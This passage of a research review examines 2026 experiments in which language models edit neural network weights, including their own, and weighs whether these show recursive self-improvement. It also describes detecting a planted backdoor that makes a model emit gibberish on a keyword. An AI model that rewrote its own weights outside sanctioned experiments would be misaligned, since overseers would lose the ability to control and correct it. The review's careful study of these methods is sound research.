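Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, found a similar result with a different kind of random change. Helpful changes to a small model were rare, but some produced large gains. They drew 352 random edits for each of two sets of mathematics problems and applied them one at a time to a model with 0.8 billion weights. Each edit changed one or two of the matrices and lists that hold the weights. On GSM8K, 24 edits scored above the range that covers the middle 90% of results without any edit, compared with about 18 expected by chance, and 78 scored below it. After further screening, the best edit, which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, raised accuracy on the full test from 11.8% to 22.3%.

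### Running the same layers twice

A network can also improve without any change to its weights if some of its layers run more than once. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, describes how a model he built this way reached first place on a public leaderboard of open models in mid-2024. He had repeated a block of middle layers in an existing model with about 72 billion weights. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that repeating the attention part of the first layers once or twice often helps as well. (Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different tokens.)

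The choice of layers matters a great deal. In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026) duplicated three early layers of a 7-billion-weight model from Mistral, and its score on a short reasoning test rose from 29.4% to 70.6%. Those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, so the test was probably tiny. On 250 broader questions, the same model's score fell from 52.8% to 47.2%.

Panuganti concludes that duplication helps models with up to 3 billion weights and harms those with 7 billion or more. The evidence for this size limit is weak, because one of the four gains amounts to a single question out of 250 and Ng's model was far larger than the limit. The largest gain, from 16.4% to 26.4% in a model with 1.1 billion weights, is harder to attribute to chance.

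Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why simple repetition often fails. A layer, or a block of layers, adds an update to the list of numbers it receives, and the layers after it learned to expect one such update. Running the block twice applies two, which takes the numbers outside the range that the later layers can handle. In one model, six passes cut average accuracy on 16 tasks by 17.71 points. Their remedy is to take K smaller steps:

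x ← (1 − 1/K) x + (1/K) g(x)

where g(x) is the block's normal output. With K = 2, each pass moves the numbers only half as far as usual. Their full method also mixes in some of the ordinary single-pass output.

Of 45 combinations of model and test, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 barely changed and 6 got worse. The largest gain was 2.64 points. The researchers also applied settings fixed in advance to a model with 30 billion weights, and scores rose on every test, by at most 1.14 points. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) likewise reports modest but consistent gains from keeping the repeated layers close to their normal output. Extra passes need no training data, but they increase the computation needed for every answer. The gains also don't accumulate, since accuracy with small steps stays roughly level for up to 24 passes.

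### Which changes add an ability

Fact editing most clearly adds something the network did not contain, but the editor must already know the fact. Removing directions or small terms from the weights only brings out what the network already contains. Merging recombines the abilities of several networks, and the result sometimes outperforms all of the originals. Repeating layers lets a network do more computation with the knowledge it has.

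Evolution strategies are the best candidate for adding a new ability, because they can use outside scores to update the weights for hundreds of steps, as reinforcement learning does. The Countdown results don't show whether they have added one. A model that starts at 10% may be bad at the puzzle, or it may be solving more puzzles than the checker recognises. Random changes to the weights work only after extensive pre-training, and much of their gain on GSM8K came from formatting, so it seems likely that a large part of the improvement came from abilities the network already had.

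None of these experiments passes the recursion test, because the improver is always a person or a fixed search program. The search doesn't choose its noise any better when the network is at 60% accuracy than it did at 10%. A network that has become better at Countdown might have more helpful changes close to its current weights, which would reduce the computation needed for the next search. Gan and Isola found more of these changes around larger and more capable models, but those differences came from pre-training, not from earlier edits.

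## Experiments in which a language model edits another network's weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a language model choose the edits. Their blog post *Sparks of weight-space programming* describes eight experiments. They showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it in ordinary language to say what a network did, repair it, or write a new one.

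How much the results count against the sceptics depends on what the editor could use besides the weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises the experiments and repeats them with another model. The original set-ups and results were:

| Task | What GPT-6 Astra had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game that each of four networks plays | Weights as text, labels for the inputs, no tools | 4 of 4 right |
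| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | Weights as text | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language that three small text models learned, and find the parts that copy earlier text | Weights of the middle layers, Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, all copying parts found |
| Tell which of two versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M flatters its users | Weights only, then also the model's attention patterns on test prompts | 0 of 4 attempts, then 3 of 3 pairs |
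| Repair a simulated car that stalls at a ramp | Weights as text, one reply, no tools | Success in all 1,024 test runs after changing 3.5% of 171,664 weights |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | Rules and source code of the game, one reply, no tools or test games | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python and 0 to 50 batches of 128 test games | Beat two small trained networks with no test games, and an equally large one with 50 batches |
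| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | Weights, Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems with known answers | 7.9% to 48.1% on the test set MATH-500 |

In the post, one "forward pass" means a whole batch. In Kundu's version of the Qwen experiment, each batch had 64 problems, so fifty batches allowed 3,200 attempts. Each attempt could take thousands of forward passes in the usual sense.

### Writing a network by compiling a program

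In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra three times to write a network that plays Breakout, and the networks scored 514, 550 and 307. They also asked it to write networks for two altered versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Those networks averaged 515 points, while a network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version, so GPT-6 Astra was not recalling a Breakout network from its training data.

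The original Breakout network is a small program in the form of weights. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Some units track which way the ball is moving, others predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

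Kundu found the same approach when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The network has 4,610 weights, but Claude set only six of them. They compute

s = 1.0x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇

where x is the cart's position, θ is the angle of the pole, and the dots mark how fast each is changing. The network pushes the cart right if s is positive and left if it is negative. If the cart is at the centre and drifting right at 0.1 while the pole leans left by 0.02, then s = 0.17 − 0.38 = −0.21, and the network pushes left to bring the cart back under the pole. Engineers have long used such formulas, so Claude had only to remember one and put it into weights.

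This works much less well where nobody knows a good formula. Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, without showing it any images. On average, the networks identified 49.6% of digits correctly. Choosing the digit whose average picture is closest to the image gets 82.0%, and ordinary training gets 96.7%. The advantage in Breakout may also be smaller than it looks, because the trained network's 25 points are a weak baseline. Another study reports about 679 for a well-tuned version of the same training method, though it may count points differently.

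A repair can also amount to writing a new program. Kundu gave Claude the weights of a network that never got a car up a hill and another that left a lunar lander hovering. One edit raised the first network's success rate from 0% to 100%, and another raised the second's from 0% to 85.6%. But in nine of the ten attempts, Claude switched off the trained units and installed a controller from memory. GPT-6 Astra's repair of the stalled car kept more of the original network. It added a separate path through a few units per layer, which carried the car over the ramp and then switched off, leaving the trained network to drive.

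It would also be hard for a developer to have a language model write a network's weights and then improve them by gradient descent. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, the first training update removed most of the written networks' success, and so did random noise of the same size.

### What the models could read from trained weights

An editor that repairs trained weights instead of replacing them has to work out what the weights do. Goworek and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game for the post's four networks in 12 of 12 attempts, and did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. But the prompt explained which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. With that information, a person can plot the size of the first-layer weights and see roughly where each kind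 of object appears.

The researchers next trained networks on three games of their own. GPT-6 Astra recovered the layout each time but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, where the player has to stand by a mole and whack it, the model found all nine holes but inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a similar limit in image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 found a pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs. When the researcher reordered the network's outputs, Claude still found the two groups. But it named the classes as if they were in their usual order, and misidentified every pair it interpreted. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on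 animal photos. The paper concludes that Claude does accurate local arithmetic on the outer layers and fills in the rest from familiar datasets.

Python tools help a language model find structure that a calculation can reveal. Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three small text models. In all 15 attempts, Claude multiplied weight matrices and found the part that copies earlier text. But when asked which language the models had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Latin letters. GPT-6 Astra had identified the language correctly in the original experiment, which used different networks.

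An editor with this kind of partial understanding can find suspicious places in a network more easily than it can predict the effects of changing them. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. GPT-6 Astra, given only the weights, distinguished the altered model from a clean one in all 10 attempts, but never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

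### Why the Qwen edit worked so well

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a language model from Alibaba with about 0.8 billion weights. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, but often gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. This happened in 93.0% of its attempts on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, so it rarely reached an answer.

GPT-6 Astra ran the model on practice problems and traced the repetition to one direction, u, in the output of layers 15 and 19. In each of these layers, a block of 3,584 units produces the output

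y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

Here aⱼ is the activity of unit j, and wⱼ is a column of 1,024 weights. The edit subtracts a multiple of u from 64 of these columns:

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − cⱼu

The output then shifts against u whenever those units are active. The edit changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. *Tree-Ising* (2026) compares it with an edit found by a conventional optimisation method, and the paper's figures imply that it subtracts about four times as much along u as the layers normally add. It therefore resembles removing a direction with α of about 4, which reverses the layers' contribution, whereas an α of 1 would only cancel it.

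After the edit, only 33.1% of attempts reached the limit. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. The session that found the edit lasted about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

The edit could have raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 48.1% without making the model better at mathematics, because the edited model finished far more of its attempts. The original finished only 7.0%, so it would have scored low even if every finished answer had been correct. The edited model finished 66.9%, and about 72% of those answers were correct. Ling and colleagues checked this explanation on many edited versions of the same model. Almost every answer that an edit corrected was one the original had never finished, and accuracy fell nearly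 linearly as the share of unfinished answers grew.

Ling and colleagues also tested both edits that the MIT researchers had published. The better one scored 66.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH-500, close to the scores originally reported. The simpler one, which sets 256 columns in layer 15 to zero, scored 22.0% and 13.8%. The best of their random edits did about as well, with 22.3% and 14.0%, so trying a few hundred random changes could have matched the simpler edit. The random sampler had no way to produce the better edit, because GPT-6 Astra had to compute that edit's direction from the model's activity.

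A separate test in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) confirms that the better edit works. The edited model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and its correct answers on a fixed subset of 100 problems rose from 9 to 57. But the size of the gain depends on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which the gain shrinks sharply under other settings.

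Claude Opus 5.5 found another way to stop the repetition when Kundu gave it the same model. It edited the output instead of layers 15 and 19, changing the probabilities of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. It also rescaled the numbers entering the last matrix, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 batches of practice problems, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. Rescaling alone gave about 21%, and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Rescaling works like raising the sampling temperature, a setting any user can change without editing the weights.

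Other editors found more solutions. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists three edits from three runs of the same mathematics task. All three change one matrix in layer 23, but one alters 1,023 weights and another almost two million. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports stopping the repetition by gradient descent on answers the model had written with its reasoning switched off. Training 1,398 weights was enough if they were chosen using the gradient. When the weights were chosen at random, 1,398 were too few but 139,750 worked. Matteo Fischetti's note *Just sort it!* (2026) treats edits that stop repetition as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

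The number of successful edits suggests that the repetition was unusually easy to repair, but it does not show that GPT-6 Astra's diagnosis was wrong. The automatic scan in *Tree-Ising* also picked layers 15 and 19, although *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) points out that its developers had designed the method using the logs of GPT-6 Astra's work.

Gemma 3 270M did not have such a fault, as only 8.5% of its answers reached the token limit. It scored 6.8% on MATH-500 before any edit and between 7.0% and 7.7% after GPT-6 Astra's edits, depending on Astra's budget. Kundu's attempt with Claude changed its score by −0.8 points, which is within the range of chance. Neither editor could make Gemma better at the mathematics itself, perhaps because the model, with only about a third as many weights as Qwen, had no unused mathematical ability for an edit to release.

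### Installing a new ability

The strongest evidence that an edit can do more than release an existing ability comes from Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write a program p that computes new weights from a network's current weights W and some knowledge I about a new task:

W′ = p(W, I)

The program may run the network and measure its activity, but it may not use gradient descent. Claude can check up to eight candidates. Each check uses examples Claude has not seen and counts how many inputs the edit corrects or spoils on the new task and the old one. The system keeps the candidate with the best total, as long as it does almost no damage to the old task. For image classifiers, the limit on this damage is 20 of 4,000 images.

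| New task | What Claude received | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out commands that combine "jump" with other words | The complete grammar, 64 old commands, "jump" on its own | 0.0% to 99.8% |
| Carry out commands that contain "around right" | The complete grammar, 64 old commands | 17.6% to 89.6% |
| Pick up an object in a simulated room | 8 demonstrations, 64 steps of the old task | 0.0% to 98.4% |
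| Classify photographs despite noise or low contrast | 64 labelled altered images, 64 labelled clean ones | Net gains of 8.84 to 17.62 points |

In the "jump" task, the network could already combine commands such as "walk" and "look" with words like "twice", but it had seen "jump" only on its own. Claude's program set the numbers representing "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. The edit involved 257 weights and did not affect the old commands.

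Li and colleagues compared these edits with eight kinds of training by gradient descent, using the same examples, the same eight checks and the same limit on damage. On the "jump" task, training gained at most 1.21 points, but the comparison is unfair to it because gradient descent cannot use a grammar directly. When the researchers used the grammar to generate training commands, gradient descent reached 99.6% by changing 152,718 weights. Claude's edit was barely more accurate, though it changed far fewer weights.

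The comparison is fairer for picking up objects, because training used the same eight demonstrations and reached only 1.1% without harming the old task. Claude's edit also worked for objects whose colour and type had never appeared in the demonstrations. But Claude had prior knowledge of what picking something up involves, and the network could already walk to an object. In both tasks, the edit connected a new word or action to abilities the network already had.

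The image classifiers come closest to gaining a new computation. In one, Claude's program measured how noise shifts the network's activations and looked for units that were almost idle on clean images. It rewrote two such units in each of three layers to detect the shift and subtract it. The researchers intervened on these units and confirmed that they caused the improvement. Li and colleagues then reran ten of the image-classifier programs, each on five other networks trained from different starting points. Averaged over the five networks, each program kept between 83% and 110% of its original gain. Copying the finished weight changes to those networks achieved almost nothing. The repair methods therefore worked across networks, but each new network needed its own measurements and examples.

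Li and colleagues also tried adding a second ability to a network that had already received the noise edit. They asked Claude for a program that would help the network with low-contrast images. Claude could see the first program, and its checks showed any loss on noisy images. Six programs each added between 5.23 and 14.50 points on low-contrast images, while the network kept its earlier gain. The six were alternatives for the second edit, so each chain was only two edits long. These chains still did better than many chains of fact edits, in which each new edit tends to damage earlier ones.

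*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) avoids this damage by adding new parts to small language models instead of rewriting existing ones. A coding agent based on Claude wrote extra units for six reasoning tasks, each behind a gate that stays exactly at zero unless its own task appears. The units for all six tasks could work in one model without interfering with each other, but they didn't make the model better in general.

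### How much of a handle the weights offer

A language model can usefully edit trained weights, contrary to the claim that they give an editor nothing to work with. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra's repair of the stalled car, which it made from the weights without running the network. Its better Qwen edit and the noise-correcting units show what an editor can do when it can also run the network. These edits used information from outside the weights, such as a known rule, a few demonstrations or practice problems with answers. This is consistent with the sceptics' more careful argument that a useful edit needs information about the goal, as is the poor result on handwritten digits.

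The evidence is much weaker for large language models. *WeightBench* has 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Outside this benchmark, a few edits have helped larger networks. Ling and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues (2026) in which a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, edited the model and improved its accuracy in mathematics. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* describes a robot-control network with 3.6 billion weights, whose success on reworded instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0% after GPT-6 Astra edited the table that represents words. Neither result shows that editing can make a language model more capable in general.

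Goworek and colleagues suspect that using a leading language model to edit weights may cost more than training a small network from scratch. They expect this to limit weight editing as a route to recursive self-improvement.

Almost all of these results come from preprints that appeared within weeks of the MIT post, and many are based on only a few runs. Goworek and colleagues did their work in three days, and the models they were testing wrote most of the code. They point out that the post's networks and logs are now public, so future models may have seen the answers in training.

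The editor was usually a large model working on a much smaller one. It stayed unchanged in all of these experiments, so even good edits could not make it better at finding the next one.

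## Experiments in which a language model edits its own weights

When a model edits its own weights, every change also alters the editor, so recursion becomes possible. Three preprints from November 2026 describe attempts with Alibaba's Qwen models on mathematics problems. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had Qwen3.5-27B edit itself in separate sessions. Zhang and Li ran a single chain of five rounds with Qwen3.8-27B. Ling and colleagues ran many chains with Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that GPT-6 Astra had stopped from repeating itself so often. The three set-ups differ in ways that affect what they can show:

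| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the editor can use | Python, its own internal activity, 20 test runs per session | Python, its own internal activity, ready-made editing tools | A form to fill in, with statistics and up to 64 values from the weights it picks |
| Where each edit starts | The original weights | The latest weights | The latest weights |
| Which version does the editing | The original | The latest | The latest |
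| What decides whether an edit stays | The model, in most sessions after a check on reserved problems | The largest gain on 500 hidden problems | A gain on two batches of practice problems |

### How a model looks for an edit to itself

Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a set of practice problems, its own graded attempts at 256 of them, and a Python session in which it could read and replace its weights. The software blocked gradient descent. The model could request 20 runs of its edited or original weights per session, each on a whole batch of text. Some runs returned the activity inside chosen layers, and others compared the two versions on the same problems. Let dᵢ be the share of correct answers to problem i with the edit minus the share without it. The model then received the average over m problems and its standard error, which estimates how far that average could be off by chance:

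δ = (d₁ + … + dₘ) / m

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

Testing both versions on the same problems matters because small tests are noisy. The instructions to the editor in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* give the standard error of a single accuracy measurement as about 50/√n percentage points for n answers. For 128 answers, that is 4.4 points, which is larger than most of the gains in these experiments. A paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same problems, is usually much less noisy.

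In one session with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% of the model's attempts hit the limit, but nearly all of the finished ones were correct. The model computed the direction u between its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers. It first edited late layers, where the two kinds of answer differed most, but most tests of those edits showed worse results. It then removed 5% of the direction u from layer 8's two output matrices, using the rank-one edit W − αuuᵀW with α = 0.05. This edit improved results in all three of its tests, and the model submitted it. On 490 held-out problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

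The model chose an edit to a network of 27 billion weights after only 15 comparisons, so its measurements may have greatly narrowed the search. But Fan and colleagues report no random edits for comparison, and the gain of 1.1 points is barely statistically significant.

In a second version of the experiment, the model could test up to four edits side by side. Before it submitted an edit, the software checked that edit once on 256 reserved problems. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. In three of these it had found nothing worth keeping, and in two its edit had gained only 0.2 points in the check. It submitted an edit in the other three:

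| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on held-out problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3.0 to a bias in 7 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Subtract five times the component along one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | Add 0.5 to the same bias in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points (5.0 to 8.1) |

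Linear attention is a form of attention that takes less compute than standard attention, in which a layer keeps a fixed-size memory and gradually forgets its contents. The bias in sessions 1 and 8 affects how fast the layer forgets.

Sessions 2 and 8 clearly pass the gain test. The check was a poor guide to the size of the gain, since sessions 1 and 8 had the same check result but different gains. One reason may be that the check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final measurement allowed 16,384.

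Most of the improvement seems to come from finishing more answers. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers to the held-out problems, compared with 28.8% after the edit from session 2 and 26.1% after the one from session 8. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so accuracy among finished answers is overall accuracy divided by the share of answers finished. It stayed at about 86% (57.2/66.4 for the original model, 61.3/71.2 after session 2 and 63.8/73.9 after session 8).

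This is useful in practice because an edited model needs no extra computation per answer. The edit also does more than change the sampling temperature, unlike part of Claude's edit in Kundu's experiment, because Fan and colleagues' software refused edits to the output layer and edits that merely rescaled a whole matrix. But a user might have gotten some of the same answers by allowing the original model more tokens.

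### Why eight sessions did not form a chain

Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. The edits did not build on each other. Every session started from the original weights, so the edit from session 8 replaced the edit from session 2. The original model also did all the editing, so no session could benefit from an improved editor.

The rise depended on the order of the sessions, which differed only in their random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices of tokens). The three submitted edits gave accuracies of 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. All six possible orders of these results were equally likely, and accuracy rises throughout in only one of them. In the reverse order, the accuracy of the model in use would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%.

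Someone could apply the edits from sessions 2 and 8 together, since they change different weights. Their gains might overlap, because both edits reduce the number of unfinished answers. Fan and colleagues tested neither accumulation nor recursion, and they list further rounds by the edited model as future work.

### A planted fault and smaller models

A model may fail to improve itself because its weights contain no simple fault to repair, so Fan and colleagues planted one in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B. They overwrote eight rows of a matrix in layer 30 with random numbers spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's ordinary weights, and the damaged copy solved no problems. The undamaged model did the editing and was told only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

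The model first identified the earliest layers as the likely source of the damage and tried several edits that failed. It then divided the largest absolute weight in each output matrix it examined by the median absolute weight. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 for the others. The model capped the weights in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median and did the same in 19 others. The copy then solved 33.0% of 200 held-out problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

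The model diagnosed the damage better than it repaired it. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems, so the 19 unnecessary changes had lowered its score by 22 points. With only those 19 changes, it solved one problem out of 200. The full repair also raised accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text. The undamaged model scored 84.3% on those benchmarks.

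The repair shows that a model can find a gross fault from the weights and fix most of it. But the fault was deliberately made conspicuous, because noise 20 or 60 times as wide as the ordinary weights had done little harm. A simple program that looks for extreme weights might also have found it. A weakness left by training, such as poor judgement about which proof to try, need not show up as an outlier in any matrix. The repair also recovered only abilities that the undamaged model already had.

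Models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights failed at both tasks. Most of the smallest model's code crashed, and it never requested a run of its own weights. The 4-billion model tested edited versions of itself 17 times, and none of them solved anything. It kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model tested its edits on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show a loss of accuracy. It then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

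Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The evidence is thin, because each smaller model has only one complete session on its own weights. At the same token limit, the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit. Even in the second version of the experiment, only two of its eight sessions produced a significant gain. The smaller models' main weakness was that they did not consistently act on their test results, and a fixed program can do that for them.

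### A chain of five rounds

Zhang and Li's system, SelfWrite, is a true chain because each edit starts from the latest weights and the latest model writes the next edit. Each round starts with the current model answering 500 fresh problems four times each. Eight independent sessions of the same model then study these answers, the weights and the internal activity, and each returns a program that constructs one edit. An edit may add up to 64 rank-one terms to any matrix, but the total change to a matrix may be at most 10% of its size.

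The software scores all eight candidates on 500 selection problems that the model cannot read. It adopts the candidate with the largest gain if that candidate beats the current model. The next round's editors can see earlier candidates' scores and read the best programs.

The five rounds gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points on the selection problems, for a total of 2.50. In the last round, no candidate beat the current model, so it stayed unchanged. On 500 separate test problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.60% to 84.80%, a gain of 11 problems.

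The five rounds are limited evidence that gains accumulate. Zhang and Li scored every intermediate model on the test problems but published only the first and last results, so the whole gain on unseen problems could have come from the first edit. They also print an illustrative program instead of the edits that the system adopted. They do not say how many answers reached the token limit, so it is unclear whether the model got better at mathematics or, like Qwen3.5-27B, finished more answers within the limit.

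### What picking the best of eight does to a score

Scores vary by chance, so the best of eight candidates tends to look better than it is. A rough estimate, which is not in Zhang and Li's paper, shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose that all eight edits are useless, and that the difference between an edited model's score and the current model's score on one problem has a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error over 500 problems is then

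0.25 / √500 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points

The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the best of eight useless edits would therefore show a gain of about 1.42 × 1.1 ≈ 1.6 points, more than any of the five real gains.

This estimate is probably too high, because the software compares all eight candidates with the same run of the current model. If that run scored low by chance, all eight look better by the same amount, so this part of the noise doesn't affect which one is picked. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.6/√2 ≈ 1.1 points.

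The assumed standard deviation may also be too large. The original model answered correctly 76.30% of the time on the test problems and solved 82.60% of them at least once. Because these two figures are so close, there can't be many problems that the model solves only some of the time. They imply a standard deviation of at most about 0.18 from chance alone, in which case the best useless edit would gain 0.8 points or less.

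The effect also builds up over the rounds. An adopted model's score, including any luck, becomes the score that candidates in the next round must exceed, so the system in effect picks the best of 40 candidates. If all 40 were useless, the total gain would still be about 1.7 points if the standard deviation is 0.25, or 1.2 points if it is 0.18. Luck could thus account for roughly half to two thirds of the 2.50-point gain. Gains from luck alone would also tend to shrink from round to round, much as the observed gains did.

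The test problems avoid this bias because they played no part in the selection. But Zhang and Li give no confidence interval for the gain of 1.45 points on them. With a standard deviation of 0.18, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 3.0, and with 0.25 it would run from about −0.7 to 3.6. A small real gain is plausible, but they have not established it. They also did not compare the results with random edits or with a chain in which the original model remained the editor.

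### Random edits and a frozen editor

Ling and colleagues ran both of these controls, though with a much weaker editor. Qwen3.5-0.8B is too small to follow output formats reliably, so it fills in a form. It picks one or two of the 318 matrices and lists that it may edit, looks at their statistics and some of their values, and chooses a block of weights and an operation, such as multiplying the block by a number. A fixed program tests the edit on two batches of practice questions and keeps it if the model gets enough more answers right in total and does no worse on either batch. The edited model then proposes the next change.

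One version of the form listed the matrices in random order, and the other listed them by layer. Starting from the original model, the best runs with the ordered form raised accuracy from 11.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 24.7% on MATH-500. The best runs that started with the random-order form and continued with the ordered one reached 62.2% and 32.2%. These results were selected from many runs, but Ling and colleagues had also picked six ordered runs per benchmark in advance. Those runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH-500, so ordinary runs also pass the gain test.

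The model did not seem able to explain why its edits worked. For the edit behind the 61.0% result, it read the average of one list of weights, −1.979, then multiplied part of another list by that number and used it to shift the first list. Its explanation was that someone had multiplied the weights by this number by mistake. Undoing that would have required dividing by the number, but the model multiplied by it. The edit still raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 78 in one batch of 128 questions and from 20 to 87 in the other. Another explanation read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from its answer to a practice question.

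Of 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole matrix. The program kept 12% of the valid ones. In the random-order version, it tested each edit on only 64 questions and required one more correct answer to keep it, which a useless edit can easily gain by chance. More than 40% of the rounds in which it kept an edit lowered accuracy on a separate set of validation questions.

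For the first control, Ling and colleagues replaced the model with a program that drew edits at random. On GSM8K, the best random run reached 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for the best self-editing run. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of edits and reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The model's proposals therefore had some value on MATH-500, even though its explanations were often invented.

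In the second control, the original model proposed every edit, and only the copy that answered questions changed. This frozen editor did about as well on average as the editor that changed along with its edits. The comparison is the most direct evidence on recursion in the three preprints, and it shows no sign that the edits made the model better at proposing further edits.

Recursion may have had little chance to appear in this set-up. The model reasoned at length when it answered questions but not when it proposed edits. Most of the gain came from breaking the repetition in its long reasoning, so there was little reason to expect the edits to improve its short proposals. Ling and colleagues also relate the gain to reports that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even after training on spurious rewards.

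Ling and colleagues ran both controls only in the random-order version, so they have no control to compare with the 62.2% and 32.2% results. In the ordered version, 62% of the valid edits were to the first layer on the list. All 15 of the best models from this version had changes to one short list of weights in that layer, which controls how fast the layer forgets. A random search that favoured the first layer might have done equally well. The best edit to Qwen3.5-27B also affected how fast linear-attention layers forget, so these settings may be unusually easy to improve in this family of models.

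### Whether the gains keep adding up

Some of Ling and colleagues' chains did accumulate gains. One model scored 8.3% on MATH-500 in the random-order version. In the ordered version, it scored 25.4% after four rounds and 32.2% after eight more, though the last step changed only two numbers.

On GSM8K, a chain rose from 28.7% to 62.2% over eight ordered rounds. The researchers had switched to the ordered form after seeing the first results, and most of the gains came soon after the switch. A run that began with the original model and used the ordered form from the start reached 61.0%. The earlier edits therefore added little to the final result, and the rise is weaker evidence of accumulation than it seems.

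Typical chains stalled. Ling and colleagues had selected some of the continued runs in advance, regardless of their outcome. On GSM8K, these runs gained little after the fourth round, and the best one fell from 53.3% to 51.6%. On MATH-500, one gained three percentage points over eight rounds, one ended where it had started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%. Across all 12 eight-round runs on MATH-500-style problems, the edits that the program kept did not change validation accuracy on average.

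A stronger editor has also failed to build on an earlier edit. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) describes five unsuccessful attempts to improve the spatial reasoning of a model that already contained a published weight edit. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra could inspect the model's weights and internal activity. After Astra's edit, the model solved 31 of 128 problems on one test and 65 of 200 on another, down from 34 and 69. With a comparable random change it solved 26 and 67, so Astra's edit was no better than noise. Another attempt added eight units to help with one step of the reasoning. Accuracy on that step rose from 26.7% to 65.3%, but the researchers had set a minimum of 70% in advance.

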